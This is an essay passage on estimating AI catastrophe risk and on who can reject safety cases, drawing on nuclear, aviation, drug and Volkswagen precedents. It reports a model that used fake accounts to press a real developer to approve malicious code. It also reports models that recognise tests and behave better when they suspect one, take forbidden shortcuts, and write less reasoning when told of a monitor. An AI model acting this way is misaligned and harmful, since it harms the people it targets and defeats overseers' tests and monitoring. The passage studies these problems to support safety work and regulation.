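Nobody can calculate the rate of AI catastrophes from past ones. Nuclear engineers had the same problem with reactor accidents in the 1970s and partly solved it by combining the failure rates of pumps and valves. A language model, however, has no comparable parts with their own failure records.

The NRC's study of accident precursors is easier to imitate, because milder AI failures are common enough to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of AISI's July 2026 hacking exercise. That puts the rate under those conditions between 11% and 35%. In one run, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

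But nobody has validated a risk model for AI like those the NRC uses to judge how close each event came to disaster. Developers can learn which safeguards failed in these incidents, but they cannot yet use the incidents to estimate how often a catastrophe would occur.

### Rapid change between versions

A month after Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, AISI tested a newer version of it. The newer version was the first model to complete a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, 2026).

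Even estimates of the pace of change go out of date quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models then "substantially exceeded" that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. DeepMind expected its inability case to cover new models for four months. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, capabilities would grow by about 80% in that period.

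Outside reviewers may also see only an early version of a model. The Mythos 5.2 system card came out in November, but METR (2026) based its contribution on 23 September observations of an early snapshot.

This problem has also arisen in aviation, though more slowly. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing increased how far its new flight-control software could move the tailplane at a time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The safety assessment it had given the regulator still contained the smaller figure. After two crashes that killed 346 people, investigators criticised how Boeing and the regulator had handled such changes.

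Engineers usually grade each modification by its importance to safety and repeat the analyses it affects. This works well when they can tell which analyses those are. But further training can change a model's behaviour almost anywhere, so a developer has to repeat nearly all of its tests. Automated tests make that feasible, but an outside review that takes three months, as the review of DeepMind's case did, cannot keep up with monthly versions.

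### Poorly understood internals

Ground engineers also work with material they cannot fully inspect, which is why some use Peck's observational method. The closest equivalent for AI is to release a model to a few users at first, with trigger levels for withdrawing it.

Peck's restrictions apply to AI too. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot take them back, so it can no longer make the corrections his method depends on. The method is also unsuitable if the first serious failure could be catastrophic or happen too fast for anyone to respond.

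Medicine is another precedent. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before pharmacologists explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. Drug regulators can approve a medicine whose mechanism is unclear by relying on controlled trials and then on reports from patients. But an AI system might detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which soil and drugs cannot do.

### Models that can recognise a test

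UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of episodes whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

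Test recognition is an undercutting defeater because it weakens the link between good behaviour in a test and good behaviour in use. Suppose that an assessor is initially 80% sure that a model is safe. A safe model always passes a certain test, and an unsafe model that suspects nothing passes 5% of the time. After a pass,

P(safe | pass) = P(safe) / [P(safe) + P(unsafe) × P(pass | unsafe)]

which is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05), or about 99%. Now suppose that an unsafe model would recognise the test 96% of the time and always behave well when it did. It would pass about 96% of the time, and the assessor's confidence after a pass would be only 81%. The test has become almost worthless, but the assessor has no more reason to think the model unsafe than before running it. This is a pessimistic calculation, since a model that considers whether it is in a test may not conclude that it is, or behave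 any differently.

Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the exercise in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people. The model often gave invalid justifications for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model believed nothing was real.

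Experts can disagree about what good results show. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the follow-up work. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic over whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested, either of which would produce the same good scores.

Researchers can separate the two explanations by changing how much a task looks like a test. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the model Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task measured agents' behaviour. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one artificial task, and its author calls it very tentative. But a finding of this kind would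 rebut a claim that the model behaves equally well whether or not it suspects a test.

Anthropic's audits found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The company did not report whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, and cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) criticises the omission. Anthropic's August risk report does list as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

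Car regulators have faced a deliberate version of the problem of systems behaving differently under test. In 2015 American officials announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and to run their full pollution controls only then. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving the cars, and the European Union later made road tests compulsory.

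AI testers can likewise make their tests resemble ordinary use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, imitated the tools and messages of Claude Code, a programming assistant. They showed models a real session and a simulated one on an ordinary task, and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were better at spotting simulations that offered a chance to sabotage safety research.

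Souly and colleagues point out that a model's suspicion that it is being tested need not invalidate the evidence. If a task would look just as suspicious in real use, the model would suspect a test there too and should behave the same way. This reply removes the defeater only if real tasks do look as suspicious as the test tasks. It would not cover a model that changes its behavior only when it has unmistakable proof that a situation is real.

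Road tests worked because the cars could not detect the equipment on board. AI agents sometimes know that they are being monitored, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told about a monitor. The same problem can therefore affect Bloomfield and Rushby's external checks. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that some of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they expected.

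### Who can reject an estimate

In Britain, operating a nuclear reactor requires a licence. The nuclear regulator can withhold permission at stages such as construction and commissioning, and it can order a shutdown. It also publishes the risk levels it uses to judge safety cases. For accidents at a site that would kill 100 people or more, the basic level is 1 in 100,000 per year and the objective is 1 in 10 million per year.

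Nuclear regulators can act on an undercutting defeater alone. In March 1979 the NRC ordered five American reactors to shut down because a computer program had wrongly allowed some earthquake forces on their pipes to cancel out. Nobody had shown that the pipes would break. The owners had to redo the calculations before restarting, and strengthen the pipes where necessary.

The European Union has weaker but substantial powers over AI. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, such as large cyberattacks or loss of control over AI. They may give the estimate in numbers or in words such as "moderate".

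Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk but must add a safety margin. The margin has to allow for improvements in capability after the assessment, tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead.

The Code does not set the size of the margin, whereas structural engineers have recommended specific factors, such as 1.50 for wind. A company could calculate part of the margin from the rate at which capabilities grow. If it reassesses a model every six months and capabilities double every 4.7 months, it should allow for them to grow by a factor of about 2.4 between assessments. A margin is much harder to check when the estimate is a word such as "moderate", because nobody can say how far that is from the limit.

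Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But companies do not need its approval before releasing a model, so the Commission usually has to find fault with an estimate after people have begun to rely on it.

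| Power | British nuclear regulator | European Commission, for general-purpose AI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand the evidence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inspect or test independently | Yes | Yes | Only if the company agrees |
| Refuse permission in advance | Yes | No | No |
| Order a halt or withdrawal | Yes | Yes | No |

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, treats AISI's lack of powers as a central concern. The committee notes that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". The ten gaps it identifies in British arrangements include having no defined risk thresholds, no independent checks on safety claims, no requirement for safety evidence before release and no powers to halt deployment. It wants the government,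 accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

The committee can only recommend legislation. Even with new powers, a British regulator would have less control over AI than over reactors, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. Britain could bar a model from its market, but the developer could still train it abroad and use it internally there.
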